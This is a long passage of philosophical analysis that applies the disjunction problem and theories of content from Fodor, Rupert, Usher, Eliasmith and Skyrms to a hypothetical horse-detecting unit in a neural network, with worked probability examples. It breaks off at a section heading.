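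In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) consider a network that has supposedly learned to represent the age of a face. It may have learned to recognise only features that make a face look old, perhaps wrinkles and long ear lobes. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as "old", they argue, it has made no mistake from its own perspective, because it has correctly indicated wrinkles.

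If every horse in a sample stands on grass and no other image contains grass, a unit shares exactly as much information with the grass as with the horses. New pictures can separate the two. Suppose a researcher collects 100 pictures each of horses on grass, horses on sand, empty meadows and empty beaches. A unit activates for 95 of the horses on grass, 20 of the horses on sand, 80 of the meadows and none of the beaches. Across these 400 pictures, it shares about 0.49 bits with the presence of grass and only 0.02 with the presence of a horse. The researcher can conclude that the unit responds mainly to grass, or to something that goes with it, and can warn that a classifier relying on this unit will miss horses on beaches.

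Even so, the unit might not represent grass. Suppose someone sees a lit window and concludes that a neighbour is at home. The light is the evidence, but the belief is about the neighbour, and it is false if the neighbour went out and left the lamp on. Similarly, the unit might represent *horse*, use grass as evidence, and be wrong about 80 meadows. Better sampling shows which evidence the unit relies on, but not whether that evidence is also what the unit represents.

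Fodor gives an example in which correlations do even less to settle what is represented. The diameter of a coin in his pocket depends on both his body temperature and the air temperature. If either temperature is held fixed, the diameter varies with the other. He sees no grounds for saying that the coin represents one of them and that the other is just a background condition. We can make this distinction for a thermometer only because we know what it is for.

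### Error as bad prediction

One commenter on John and Steve's dialogue proposes a way to define error without mentioning purposes. A horse neuron's response to a cow at night is mistaken if and only if it leads the observer to make bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. An observer who confidently expects a horse is wrong if the light reveals a cow. But if the observer considers brown fur and black and white spots equally likely, the neuron may just mean *horse or cow at night*.

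The proposal improves on correlation because it separates *horse* from *horse or cow at night*. The same images trigger both contents, but the two differ in what someone should expect next. A researcher could test this with a network that predicts video. After a dark scene with a cow turns the unit on, the researcher would check whether the network predicts that a horse or a cow will appear when a lamp comes on. John mentions a similar possibility, that a network that removes noise from images might turn a picture of a cow at night into a picture of a horse.

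Many networks make no such predictions. An image classifier only outputs a label, so it has no expectation for the flashlight to violate. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya argue on similar grounds that a feed-forward network, in which signals pass only from the first layer to the last, does not represent anything in the full sense. On their view, someone who mistakes a rope for a snake represents a snake because they assume that it can move and bite, and could discover that it cannot. They say a feed-forward network makes no assumptions about hidden properties that it could itself discover to be false. One could treat the classifier's label as a prediction of what a human labeller would say. But the labeller's judgement would then set the standard for correctness, and Fodor objected when Dretske relied on a teacher for the same kind of help.

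Good training also tends to remove the errors that the proposal was meant to explain. Suppose the later layers can use only the horse unit and have learned how often its triggers are horses. When the unit activates, they will predict a horse with probability 0.75 and a cow with probability 0.25. A cow does not refute that prediction, just as a dry day does not refute a forecast of a 75 per cent chance of rain. By the commenter's reasoning, *horse or cow at night* would then accurately describe the unit's meaning, and none of the 30 night cows would count as an error. On this standard, the unit can be wrong only if the later layers are more confident than the evidence allows.

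A bad prediction can also result from an error elsewhere in the network. Suppose the unit correctly responds to a horse, but a later layer has learned that horses have horns and predicts a horned animal. The unit's activation helped to produce the bad prediction, but the activation was correct. Another commenter notes that later circuitry might catch a detector's errors. If the unit activates for a cow and that circuitry corrects the prediction, the proposal implies that the activation was not an error, because nothing went wrong afterwards. To locate the error, we already need to know what the unit and the later layers each represent.

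A language model can predict text well while writing something false. Steve says that a model that writes "the earth is flat" may be doing a good job of predicting the next words, and so may not be misrepresenting anything by its own standard. Anyone can check a next-word prediction directly against the next word, but this check concerns the text, not the shape of the Earth. To say that the model is wrong about the Earth, a defender of the proposal would need to identify a prediction about the Earth itself and explain what makes it about the Earth rather than the text.

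### Similar models need not share a content

Researchers sometimes look for evidence of content by comparing models. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, large models develop similar internal representations because they all approximate the structure of one underlying reality. To measure this similarity, researchers calculate how similar each model's activations are for the two inputs in a pair, and repeat this for many pairs. Two models are aligned if they match in which pairs have similar activations and which have different ones. Huh and colleagues found that alignment grew as models became larger and better, even between models that process different kinds of data.

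Landau and Keren use the disjunction problem to argue against inferring what the models represent from this alignment. They say alignment can show that two systems organise their inputs similarly, but it cannot explain why a state has one content and not another, or how to tell a correct representation from an error. Suppose two classifiers each have a horse unit, and the two units respond identically to all 1,000 images. The units would be equally well aligned whether both represent *horse* and make the same 30 mistakes about cows, or both represent *horse or cow at night* and make none.

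A shared mistake can even increase alignment. If a third classifier learned to tell cows at night from horses, its similarities for those pairs of images would differ from those of the two classifiers that confuse the animals. On those pairs alone, the first two would be better aligned with each other than with the third.

Landau and Keren acknowledge a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. They object to the further claim that this convergence reveals the structure of reality itself. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who question how much of the measured alignment is genuine.

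Alignment between image models and text models could help a defender of the hypothesis rule out one unwanted disjunction, but it would not show that the models' states have any content in common. Darkness can make a cow look like a horse without making a sentence about a cow read like one about a horse. If an image model and a text model both distinguish horses from cows at night, then neither model's horse state is likely to have the content *horse or cow at night*. However, the image model's states might still represent how things look, while the text model's states represent how people use words. Things that look alike often turn up in similar sentences, so the two sets of states could match closely even then.

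## Fodor's answer: asymmetric dependence

Fodor's solution to the disjunction problem depends on how a state's causes relate to one another, not on how often each one triggers it. On this view, a cow at night activates the horse unit only because horses do and the cow looks like a horse. If horses no longer activated the unit, cows at night wouldn't either. But horses would still activate it if cows at night stopped doing so, perhaps because the network had learned to tell the two animals apart.

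Fodor published the theory in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised it in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990), which contains what Cohen, in *Information and Content*, calls his most complete statement of it. In the 1990 version, the unit's being on represents *horse* if:

1. It is a law that horses turn the unit on.
2. Horses have actually turned the unit on at some time.
3. Anything else that actually turns the unit on depends on horses for its effect. If horses did not turn the unit on, the other thing would not either, but if the other thing did not, horses still would.

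The laws hold only when other things are equal, so the 10 horses that leave the unit off need not count against the first condition if something such as poor light explains them. The third condition, asymmetric dependence, excludes *horse or cow at night* because the unit's link with that wider category depends on its link with horses, but the reverse is not true. The condition also covers associations, so if a picture of an empty saddle turns the unit on only because horses do, the unit still represents *horse*.

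### Laws at a time, not events in a history

Fodor requires the dependence expressed by "because" to hold between laws at a single time, so that breaking one link would immediately break the other. He does this to exclude dependence that is only historical. After Pavlov's training, for example, a bell makes a dog salivate only because food already did. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if the third condition concerned history, salivation would represent food, but it plainly isn't a thought about anything.

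The historical order can be the opposite of the present dependence. Cohen describes someone who learned what aardvarks are entirely from pictures. Aardvarks came to trigger the person's thought of aardvarks only because pictures had done so first. Fodor thinks the dependence is reversed once the person has the concept, so that pictures now trigger the thought only because aardvarks would.

Fodor wanted a theory that needed neither a learning history nor a function. He had already rejected Dretske's learning period, and Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, reports three of Fodor's objections to evolved functions. First, natural selection can favour a mechanism that hides the truth as well as one that tracks it. Second, functions are vague in the very cases where the disjunction problem arises. If there are flies but no pellets near a frog, a frog that hunts flies eats the same things as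 one that hunts flies or pellets, so selection can't favour one over the other. Third, a thought about horses can cause a thought about cows in a mind that is working perfectly, so good working order does not guarantee that a state represents its cause.

### Where the dependence comes from

A thought of a horse is presumably some pattern of activity in the brain, and many things could cause that pattern. Critics ask why a cow at night should be able to cause it only because horses can. The natural answer, that the person mistakes the cow for a horse, relies on what the state means, which Fodor needed the dependence to explain. Cohen finds the same problem in the phrase "other things being equal". Looking through a microscope stops someone from recognising an aardvark but is necessary for recognising a paramecium, so we can't say which conditions have to be right until we know what the state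 represents.

Fodor replied that he was offering only sufficient conditions, so he had to show that a state would mean *horse* if it met them, not that any actual state does. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* rejects this defence and argues that we must ask whether the laws show the required dependence in actual cases. It also gives a reason to doubt that they do. If we removed the part of the mechanism that only the content-fixing law uses, that law would break and the others would remain. Fodor's reply is in any case little help to an interpretability researcher, who wants to know what an actual unit represents.

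Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Adams and Aizawa, is that a drug or an electrode could trigger the state whether or not horses do. The equivalent for a network is an intervention that turns the unit on directly. The 1990 wording covers only things that actually turn the unit on, so an intervention that nobody has performed is not a counterexample. Taken literally, though, this wording implies that the unit would lose its content the first time a researcher set it by hand. A defender could count only causes that arrive through the network's input, since a network's input is easier to define than a brain's.

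### Appearances and look-alikes

Horses affect the unit only through how they look, which could make the dependence run the wrong way. Suppose that every horse produced the same image on the retina, and that this image triggered the thought. If the image stopped triggering the thought, horses would stop triggering it too, but if horses came to look different, the old image would still trigger it. On Fodor's account, the thought would then represent the image rather than the horse.

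Fodor answered that no single image, or definite list of images, plays this role. Someone with the right background beliefs can recognise a cow from a brief glimpse or a faint smell, so almost anything could connect cows with the thought of a cow. He held that a simple concept cannot represent such an open-ended list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this answer creates another problem, because if many appearances each trigger the thought independently, there may be no single law on which all the others depend, and the theory then gives the thought no content.

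Fodor's answer is weaker for an image classifier. The classifier's frozen weights determine exactly which grids of pixel values turn the unit on. The set of grids is enormous but fixed, because the network cannot acquire new beliefs about horses. If those grids stopped turning the unit on, horses would no longer turn it on either, but if horses changed their appearance, the grids would still turn it on. The unit would therefore represent *grid that turns this unit on* and could never be wrong. Fodor might reply that no law covers such an arbitrary collection of grids, but in a deterministic network they turn the unit on more reliably than horses do.

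Look-alikes cause a different problem. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once could not tell them apart and called both jade. If jadeite had stopped triggering the thought of jade, nephrite would have stopped too, and vice versa. The dependence is symmetric, so by Fodor's conditions the thought represents neither mineral. It doesn't represent jade in general either, because the link to jade in general and the links to the two minerals also depend on each other.

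Fodor discussed the problem using XYZ, an imaginary, chemically different liquid that people cannot tell from water. For "water" to apply only to H₂O, he argued, we would just need a way to tell the liquids apart. For it to apply only to XYZ, we would also have to give up our disposition to use the word only for the same kind of stuff as our local samples. The H₂O-only world therefore involves fewer changes and is closer to ours. Boghossian objects that the changes may differ in size. A slight change to our nasal tissue might let us smell XYZ, while making H₂O unmistakable might take a far larger one. In purely physical terms, the XYZ-only world could then be closer. We could avoid this result by giving extra weight to a change in what people intend by "water", but then the theory would assume the kind of fact it is supposed to explain.

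The second condition was meant to help here, since XYZ has never actually caused anyone to think of water. Boghossian replies that the condition rules out simple concepts of things that don't exist, such as unicorns. It also fails if traces of XYZ are present in our rivers. The condition would not exclude cows at night, because 30 of them have already turned the horse unit on.

Some pairs cannot be separated even in principle. Wherever there is a horse, there are also undetached parts of a horse, so neither link could break without the other breaking too. Cohen reports that Fodor later tried to settle such cases by looking at the inferences a person draws. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan says that none of the available informational or functional theories can pick out content this fine-grained.

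### Breaking the horse unit's links

Nobody can stop horses from triggering a thought in someone's brain while leaving everything else alone, but neural networks are more accessible. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that we can know almost everything about an AI system's algorithm, including what it would do under different conditions. Anyone who has the weights can also change them. This access suggests two ways to test Fodor's third condition, both thought experiments constructed for the horse unit and not published methods.

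One test is to delete the features that only horses trigger and see whether the unit also stops responding to night cows. This test cannot give the result Fodor needs, because deleting features that are zero for every night cow doesn't change the network's calculations for those images, and the same 30 cows will still turn the unit on. At most, the deletion can break the horse link and leave the cow link intact, which would count against asymmetric dependence. If the unit does stop responding to night cows, they must have been triggering the deleted features too.

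Deleting a shared feature is no more helpful. Suppose, to simplify, that the unit adds 2 for a large four-legged shape and 1 for a mane, subtracts 2 for visible patches, and turns on if the total is above 1.5. A horse scores 3. A patched cow scores 0 by day but 2 at night, when the patches are invisible. Four changes to the unit have four different results:

| Change to the unit | Horse | Cow at night | Link that breaks |
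|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore manes | 2, on | 2, on | Neither |
| Ignore the shape | 1, off | 0, off | Both |
| Raise the threshold to 2.5 | 3, on | 2, off | Night cows only |
| Subtract 1 for a mane | 1, off | 2, on | Horses only |

Removing the shape breaks both links, as with the two kinds of jade. But the last two rows show that either link can also break alone. So if horses did not turn the unit on, night cows might or might not still do so, depending on which altered network we consider.

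Fodor faced the same difficulty with words. "Cow" could have meant *cat*, so there are possible worlds in which cats trigger the word and cows do not. As Boghossian explains, Fodor requires only that a world in which cows alone trigger the word be closer to ours than any world in which other things trigger it and cows do not. Boghossian asks, "closer with respect to what?"

One could measure nearness by the smallest change needed to any one of the unit's weights or its threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.5 is enough to stop cows at night from turning the unit on, while horses still do. To stop only the horses, the weight for manes must fall by 1.5, from 1 to −0.5. The network in which only horses turn the unit on is therefore nearer, so the unit represents *horse*, as Fodor would want.

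Now suppose the part of the network that detects manes produced a signal ten times as large, and the unit's weight on it were 0.1 instead of 1. The unit would respond to every image exactly as before. But reducing that weight by only 0.15 would now make the unit stop responding to horses while still responding to cows at night. By the same measure, the unit would represent *cow at night*, and its response to every horse would be an error.

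Counting changed responses avoids this problem, because the count doesn't depend on how the network computes them. Among the original 1,000 images, losing only the night cows changes 30 responses and losing only the horses changes 90, so the content would be *horse*. With ten times as many night cows in the sample, losing them would change 300 responses, and the content would be *cow at night*. The content would again depend on which images the researcher had collected.

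### Retraining without horses

The other test is to retrain the network to find out what it would be like without the horse link. The developers could remove every horse from the training set, start from the same initial weights and train again. If no unit in the new network responded to cows at night as the old unit did, that would show that the response had developed because of horses. But this dependence is historical, and Fodor ruled out historical dependence because of cases like Pavlov's dog. It may also be impossible to say which unit in the new network corresponds to the old unit, since the one in the same position might now respond to bicycles. And if the training set still contained donkeys and deer, some unit might learn the same shape and respond to horses without having been trained on them, so the horse link would remain.

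Further training of the existing network is closer to what Fodor had in mind. If a researcher trained only the simplified unit, in small steps, until horses no longer turned it on, gradient descent, the standard training method, would lower the weights for shape and mane by 0.5 each and raise the threshold by 0.5 to 2. A horse would then score 2 and a night cow 1.5, so neither would exceed the threshold. If the researcher instead trained the original unit to ignore night cows, the shape weight would fall to 1.75 and the threshold would rise to 1.75. Night cows would no longer turn the unit on, but horses would still do so with a score of 2.75, which gives the asymmetry that Fodor's theory requires.

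The result is fragile. With the larger mane signal, training the unit not to respond to horses would mostly reduce the weight for manes, and night cows would still activate the unit. The researcher could also get the same outcome by rewarding the unit for responding to night cows during this training.

The asymmetry, where it appears, arises because horses turn the unit on more strongly than night cows do, scoring 3 against 2. Anything that turned the unit on more strongly than horses could take their place in the test. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of an empty street so that it contains three times as much of the shape signal as a horse, but no mane, and scores 6. Training the original unit to ignore horses would leave the altered street with a score of 4.5, well above the threshold. Training it to ignore the altered street would also stop it from responding to horses. By this test,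 once such a picture had turned the unit on, the unit would represent *altered street*, and its response to any horse would count as an error.

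## Content as the strongest statistical link

Fodor's conditions compare a network with altered versions of itself, and the result depends on how one alters it. Several other theories consider only the network as it is. They define a state's content as the property that has the strongest statistical link with that state. Mutual information, which averages over the unit's on and off states, ranked *horse or cow at night* above *horse*, but most of these theories use measures that reverse the ranking.

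### From world to state and from state to world

Every link between a unit and a property involves two conditional probabilities. The world-to-state probability, P(on | horse), is the probability that the unit is on given a horse. For the horse unit, it is 90/100, or 0.9. The state-to-world probability, P(horse | on), is the probability that there is a horse given that the unit is on. It is 90/120, or 0.75.

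The philosopher Dan Lloyd chose the state-to-world direction. According to Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, Lloyd's central idea was that a state represents whichever event is most probable given that state. This makes the disjunction problem worse, because P(horse or cow at night | on) is 1, as are the probabilities of *animal* and *image*. A category is always at least as probable as any narrower one inside it, so no candidate can be more probable than the broadest.

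Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, goes from world to state. His theory covers mental symbols for natural kinds, the kinds of thing that natural science studies, such as gold or tigers. For a kind K and a symbol t, he calculates

success rate = (times members of K have caused t) / (times members of K have caused any symbol).

The symbol applies to the kind with the highest success rate. That rate need not be high, and it doesn't matter how often other things cause the symbol. Rupert says that horses may cause only 5 per cent of his thoughts of horses, since most come from conversation or from other thoughts. But when a horse makes him think of anything, he nearly always thinks of a horse.

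If a member of the kind activates no unit in the layer, the denominator excludes it. If 4 of the 10 horses that failed to activate this unit had activated no other unit either, the success rate would be 90/96, or 0.94. If every image activates at least one unit, as is likely in a large layer, the success rate equals P(on | horse).

The psychologist Marius Usher uses both directions. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), he proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, whatever actually caused it on a given occasion. As Artiga and Sebastián set out his theory, a state R represents S if and only if

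P(R | S) > P(R | S′) for every other property S′, and

P(S | R) > P(S | R′) for every other state R′.

The condition on properties picks the property that most dependably produces the state. The condition on states requires that no other state be a better sign of that property. Suppose a second unit responds to animals in general and comes on for 95 of the 100 horses and for 300 other images. It responds to horses slightly more often than the horse unit does, but when it is on, the probability of a horse is only 0.24 (95/395). So it does not represent *horse*, even if horses turn it on more dependably than anything else does.

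Usher derives both conditions from Shannon's measure, applied to a single state R and a single property S instead of averaged over all the possibilities. The measure is then the logarithm of P(R | S)/P(R), and by Bayes' theorem this ratio equals P(S | R)/P(S). Scarantino's change in bits uses the same ratio. For any one state, P(R) is the same for every property, so ranking properties by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by P(R | S).

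| Proposed content Z | Probability of Z given "on" | Probability of "on" given Z | Ratio of P(Z given on) to P(Z) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Horse | 0.75 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
| Horse or cow at night | 1 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| Cow at night | 0.25 | 0.6 | 5 |

*Horse* comes first in the last two columns because a disjunction of non-overlapping categories can't have a higher world-to-state probability than every one of its members. Its probability is a weighted average of theirs, which here is 0.8, between 0.9 and 0.6. Mutual information has no such limit, because a category also scores higher for covering more of the occasions on which the unit comes on.

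These measures also allow a state to be wrong most of the time. Suppose a sample of 1,000 images contained only 10 horses but 500 cows at night, and the unit responded to each at the same rates as before. It would activate for 9 horses and 300 cows. About 97 per cent of its activations would be mistakes, but it would still represent *horse*, because its response rate is higher for horses (0.9) than for cows at night (0.6). Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder’s SINBAD Neurosemantics*, gives the example of a vulnerable animal that raises many false alarms about danger.

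### Eliasmith's two levels, and Skyrms's list

Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, uses the same ratio but calculates it over all stimulus conditions, such as different distances and lighting. What a group of neurons represents depends on the set of causes with which it has the highest statistical dependence across these conditions. He applies the same rule to a single occasion to find what the neurons are responding to on that occasion. If the two results differ, the neurons are misrepresenting.

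His example is a blowfly neuron that responds to horizontal movement across the visual field. An experimenter can also make it fire by flashing stationary lights in quick succession. On that occasion the firing depends most on the flashes, but across all conditions it depends most on movement, so the fly misrepresents the flashes as movement. Similarly, when a cow at night activates the horse unit, the unit responds to the cow but represents it as a horse.

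Eliasmith also requires a causal connection, which he understands as a transfer of energy. When two people look at the same cat, their brain states may have a stronger statistical link to each other than to the cat. No energy passes between their brains, so neither state is about the other. Without this requirement, two copies of a network running on the same images would raise the same problem, because each unit's activations perfectly match those of its counterpart in the other copy.

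The philosopher Brian Skyrms does not choose a single correlate. In his book *Signals* (2010), the informational content of a signal is a list that gives, for each possible state of the world s,

log [P(s | signal) / P(s)].

This runs from state to world, and for the horse unit it gives the same changes in bits as Scarantino's definition. Skyrms turns the list into a statement by removing the possibilities that the signal rules out, which leaves *horse or cow at night*. Critics have pointed out that such a statement can never be false, because a situation in which the signal occurs can't have zero probability given the signal.

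For Skyrms, a signal misinforms if it raises the probability of something that is not the case. By this standard, the unit misinforms when a cow at night turns it on, because its activation raises the probability that a horse is present. But its activation also raises the probability that a cow is present at night, so the unit also misinforms whenever a horse turns it on.

### Who decides which properties may compete

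The comparison so far has included only a few candidates. If any set of images can be a candidate, *horse* scores lower on every measure than the set of 120 images that turned the unit on. That set has the highest possible mutual information with the unit, as before, and its P(on | Z) is 1. Its ratio is 1/0.12, or 8.3, compared with 7.5 for *horse*.

On the world-to-state measure, any smaller set drawn from those 120 images also scores 1, even a set containing just one photograph of a cow at night. If all 60 of the side-on horses turn the unit on, *side-on horse* beats *horse* too. Even a disjunction can beat *horse* if one of its members is narrow enough. Suppose the 30 cows at night that turn the unit on are the only ones that look like horses. Then *horse or horse-like cow at night* scores 120/130, or 0.92. The world-to-state measure therefore favors contents narrow enough to have no misses,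 whereas mutual information tended to favor contents wide enough to cover every trigger.

Rupert admits that his theory can't solve the disjunction problem if a term's candidate referents include categories such as horses-or-cows, so he allows only natural kinds. He argues that anyone who wants to explain reference in terms of natural science should take the list of candidates from natural science, and no science studies horses together with the cows that people mistake for them. We can describe everything that has shattered a windscreen in purely physical terms, but that doesn't make those things a natural kind. He also argues that psychology explains more when it assumes that people think about natural kinds.

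Side-on horses resemble a case that a referee put to Rupert, in which stereotypical tigers cause the thought of a tiger more reliably than tigers in general do. Rupert replies that stereotypical tigers are not a natural kind. If they were a natural kind with a success rate close to that of all tigers, the symbol would apply to both kinds, and so would still cover all tigers and nothing else. He adds that if neither answer works, it is unclear why psychology would need the symbol to cover every tiger.

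The list is hard to keep short. A male chimpanzee might have a single symbol for females with the swelling that signals fertility, so Rupert allows some combinations of natural kinds to count as natural kinds. He is uneasy about how many more that would admit. For example, *cow at night* might qualify, because biologists study how cattle behave after dark. The list is also too short for many networks. An image classifier may have been trained to recognise mugs and wedding dresses, and its early layers may respond to edges and textures. On Rupert's theory, no unit could represent a mug if natural science doesn't study mugs.

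Eliasmith takes his candidates from successful theories in general. Physicists use velocities to explain a great deal, and have no comparable use for a category of velocities and nearby flashes. He also excludes candidates that mention a stimulus condition. He argues that measuring the dependence between a state and a dog-seen-in-fog under all conditions would be contradictory, since most conditions don't involve fog. This rule would remove *cow at night*, leaving *cow*.

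Once it is gone, the choice of measure matters much less. The original table did not separate cows by day, so suppose that 150 of the 850 other images show them. The world-to-state probability is then 0.9 for horses, 0.15 for cows and 0.4 for *horse or cow*. *Horse* now scores higher even on mutual information, at 0.29 bits against 0.24 for *horse or cow*. So restricting the list can solve the disjunction problem without changing the measure. But someone has to decide which descriptions name a kind of thing and which name a condition. Darkness seems to be a condition and being brown a property of the horse, yet both change the pixels. Eliasmith suggests leaving that decision to biology and to the experimental sciences that already vary stimulus conditions.

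Usher compares a candidate content with the other kinds the network has learned. For a classifier, it is natural to use the labels as these kinds, which gives sensible results for the output layer but odd ones for hidden units. Suppose a unit responds to stripes and activates for 98 per cent of zebras and 97 per cent of striped shirts. If the labels include *zebra* but neither *stripes* nor *striped shirt*, the unit represents *zebra*. Adding *stripes* to the list isn't enough, because the unit's activation rate for *stripes* is an average over all striped things and so falls below 98 per cent. Rupert's treatment of near-ties would help because it combines the nearly tied kinds, and zebras and striped things together are just the striped things.

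In interpretability research, the person who labels the data usually supplies the list of candidate properties. A researcher with labels for 50 properties can find which one has the highest P(on | Z). If it is *horse*, the result supports the claim that the unit represents *horse* rather than any of the other 49 properties, but not rather than something nobody thought to label.

### Look-alikes that do better than the real thing

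Artiga and Sebastián argue that even with an agreed list, these theories rule out some errors that should be possible. Their example is the drone fly, a harmless insect that predators avoid because it looks like a honeybee. Suppose a predator's brain state responds equally often to both insects. Neither then has the higher world-to-state probability, so the theory doesn't imply that the state represents bees. Bees might also evolve to look less like typical bees once mimics have made that appearance less effective. Drone flies would then trigger the state more reliably than bees, so the theory would imply that the state represents drone flies. But a predator that recognised the insect as a harmless fly would have no reason to avoid it.

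An equivalent case for a network would be a unit that responds to 90 per cent of horses and 95 per cent of donkeys. The theory assigns it the content *donkey* and counts every response to a horse as an error. This is a strange result if training on horses produced the unit and later layers use it to choose the label "horse". The altered street scenes from earlier cause a similar problem. They all turn the unit on, so if *altered street* is on the list, even one such scene is enough to displace *horse*, which was not the case with mutual information.

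One reply is to exclude altered streets from the list, but a list that includes horses and honeybees can hardly exclude donkeys and drone flies. Another is to accept the content that the theory assigns. Rupert considers females of some species whose symbol for males of their own species responds more reliably to males of another, without harm to the females. He says it is unclear what the symbol should then apply to. Usher's general view also supports accepting the assigned content, because he thinks content depends on how a system sorts things now, not on its history. He cites experiments in which monkeys learned to tell cats from dogs and then had to sort the same animals by a different feature. Some neurons that had responded to cats came to respond to the new feature, and Usher says that their content changed with their responses. His view implies that if developers retrained a classifier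 to sort animals by leg length, the content of its units would also change with their responses.

Someone could also say that the unit represents a shape that horses and donkeys share, rather than either animal. Artiga and Sebastián reply that people can plainly think about bees, not just about things that look like bees. This reply has less force for an image classifier, since nobody has an independent reason to think it has thoughts about horses. But if shapes are candidates for what the unit represents, so are other things that lie between the horse and the unit.

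### Content too close to the unit

A horse affects the unit through a chain of causes. Light reflects off the horse into a camera, the camera produces pixels, and each layer passes activations to the next. Artiga and Sebastián argue that a state normally has a stronger statistical link with nearer causes than with more distant ones, such as the horse. In their example, some activity in a brain area that responds to faces correlates well with faces, but probably better with activity at an earlier stage of vision. By these theories, the activity in the face area would then represent that earlier activity.

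In a deterministic network, if the previous layer has any of the activation patterns that turn the unit on, the probability that the unit comes on is exactly 1. The same holds for the corresponding patterns in every earlier layer and for the corresponding grids of pixels. All of these have a stronger statistical link to the unit than *horse*, for which the probability is 0.9. Roche and Sober found the same combination in their survey, where a statistical theory that handles disjunctions fails on distance.

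Eliasmith dealt with this difficulty by adding a rule that a state cannot refer to something if the system's own computations account for the statistical link between them. This excludes the earlier layers as things the state could refer to, and also the pixels if we count the input as part of the computation. Artiga and Sebastián object that many philosophers define computation as the processing of representations, so the rule may assume what it should explain. The objection is weaker for an artificial network, because its weights and operations specify the computation whatever anyone thinks it represents.

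They also say that the rule excludes too much and too little. It excludes too much because some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body. Eliasmith allows this only where the link runs outside the system's own computation, as when someone thinks about a neural state while watching a live scan of their own brain. A language model might have a unit that tracks how uncertain its earlier layers are. Under his rule, that unit couldn't represent the uncertainty, though that would be an obvious content for it.

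The rule excludes too little because light and appearances are also outside the network. Suppose the only things that look like horses are 95 of the horses, 90 of which turned the unit on, and the 30 cows that turned it on. *Horse-looking thing* then scores 120/125, or 0.96, which is higher than the score for *horse*.

Eliasmith gives three reasons to think that a state refers to a dog, say, rather than to the light coming from it. First, the simplest description of all the relevant light is that it came from the dog. Second, dogs also have a smell, a sound and a feel, which no set of photons accounts for. Third, we go on to ascribe properties such as being vicious, which dogs can have and photons can't. The second reason fails for a classifier that receives only images, though it might work for a network that also takes in sound and text. The other two may be good reasons, but they rely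 on simplicity and on what the system does next, neither of which is a measure of statistical dependence. Artiga and Sebastián conclude more generally that if states correlate best with near causes but usually represent distant ones, it is unclear how far information explains what they represent.

### One unit, one content

Because these theories select only the strongest link, they have trouble when a state has two contents or two states share one. In human vision, physically different mixtures of light can produce the same response in the eye's colour receptors. Artiga and Sebastián think that a later brain state that responds to two such colours should represent either one. But if one colour triggers the state slightly more dependably, these theories imply that the state represents only that colour. Likewise, a unit that responds to 90 per cent of horses and 89 per cent of submarines would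 represent only horses, and every response to a submarine would count as an error.

Rupert allows a symbol to apply to several kinds if their success rates are roughly equal and well above all the others. The unit would then represent both horses and submarines. But if it also responded to 88 per cent of donkeys, it would represent donkeys too, even if the network was misclassifying them as horses. Success rates therefore can't distinguish an ambiguous state from one that regularly misrepresents one kind as another.

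Usher's condition on states causes the opposite problem because it allows only one state to represent a given thing. Artiga and Sebastián point out that vision and hearing can both represent the path of a moving object. Networks also often contain redundant units. Suppose another unit comes on for 80 of the horses and for 20 other images, none of them cows at night. The probability of a horse when this unit is on is 0.8, compared with 0.75 for the original horse unit. The original unit then no longer represents *horse*, although it has not changed. If two units are exact copies, neither gives a higher probability than the other, so neither represents anything. Replacing "greater than" with "at least as great as" would solve the problem for exact copies, but a unit with a slightly lower probability would still represent nothing.

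Artiga and Sebastián object that these theories make content depend on how common things are, as if one could change what a frog's brain state represents "by simply killing some bees". The objection doesn't apply to the condition on properties, because P(on | horse) doesn't depend on how many horses there are, but it does apply to the condition on states. In the same example, if we remove half of the nighttime cows from the sample, 15 of the remaining 25 turn the original unit on, and the probability of a horse given that the unit is on rises to 90/105, or 0.86. The original unit now represents *horse* and its rival doesn't. Rupert avoids both problems because he has no condition on states.

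### Why the state represents anything

Artiga and Sebastián also object that the theory wouldn't explain why these states are representations in the first place, even if it could be repaired to pick out the right property for every state. Anything with causes and effects carries information, so almost anything has a strongest correlate. A unit in an untrained network with random weights will have a highest-scoring property on whatever list we choose, and so will the temperature of the chip that runs the network.

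One response is that statistical correlations are enough to give a state content. Isaac (2018) assumes this and treats which content the state has as a separate question. This position is consistent, and close to what Baker and colleagues call Level 1, but it implies that the untrained unit also represents something.

Eliasmith's theory goes further, because he does not equate a state's content with what it refers to. He imagines a neural state that occurs whenever something blue is in view, but that the brain never uses to pick out blue things. An outside observer could use the state to detect blue, but he thinks it would be odd to say that it means *blue* to the animal. In later work, he determines content by combining the strongest statistical dependence with the decoders that define how the brain then transforms the state. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero would then have a strongest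 correlate but no content for the network.

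## Content from function and training

The statistical theories rank the things a unit is linked to, but they don't give the unit a function that it could fail to perform. A fuel gauge has such a function because the manufacturer fitted it to show how much petrol is left. When it sticks at "full" it is wrong, however often it sticks. Teleosemantic theories, which explain content by function, look for a similar function in states that nobody designed.

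In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He tested this on marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this steers them downwards, away from the oxygen near the surface, which is poisonous to them. A bar magnet can steer them up into the oxygen and kill them. When this happens, the tiny magnets misrepresent where the oxygen-poor water is if their function is to indicate it, but not if their function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske thought that nothing about so simple a creature settled which function they have. He argued that a creature that can keep learning new signs of the same thing is different, because no fixed list of nearby stimuli then covers everything its state responds to.

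### How learning recruits a state

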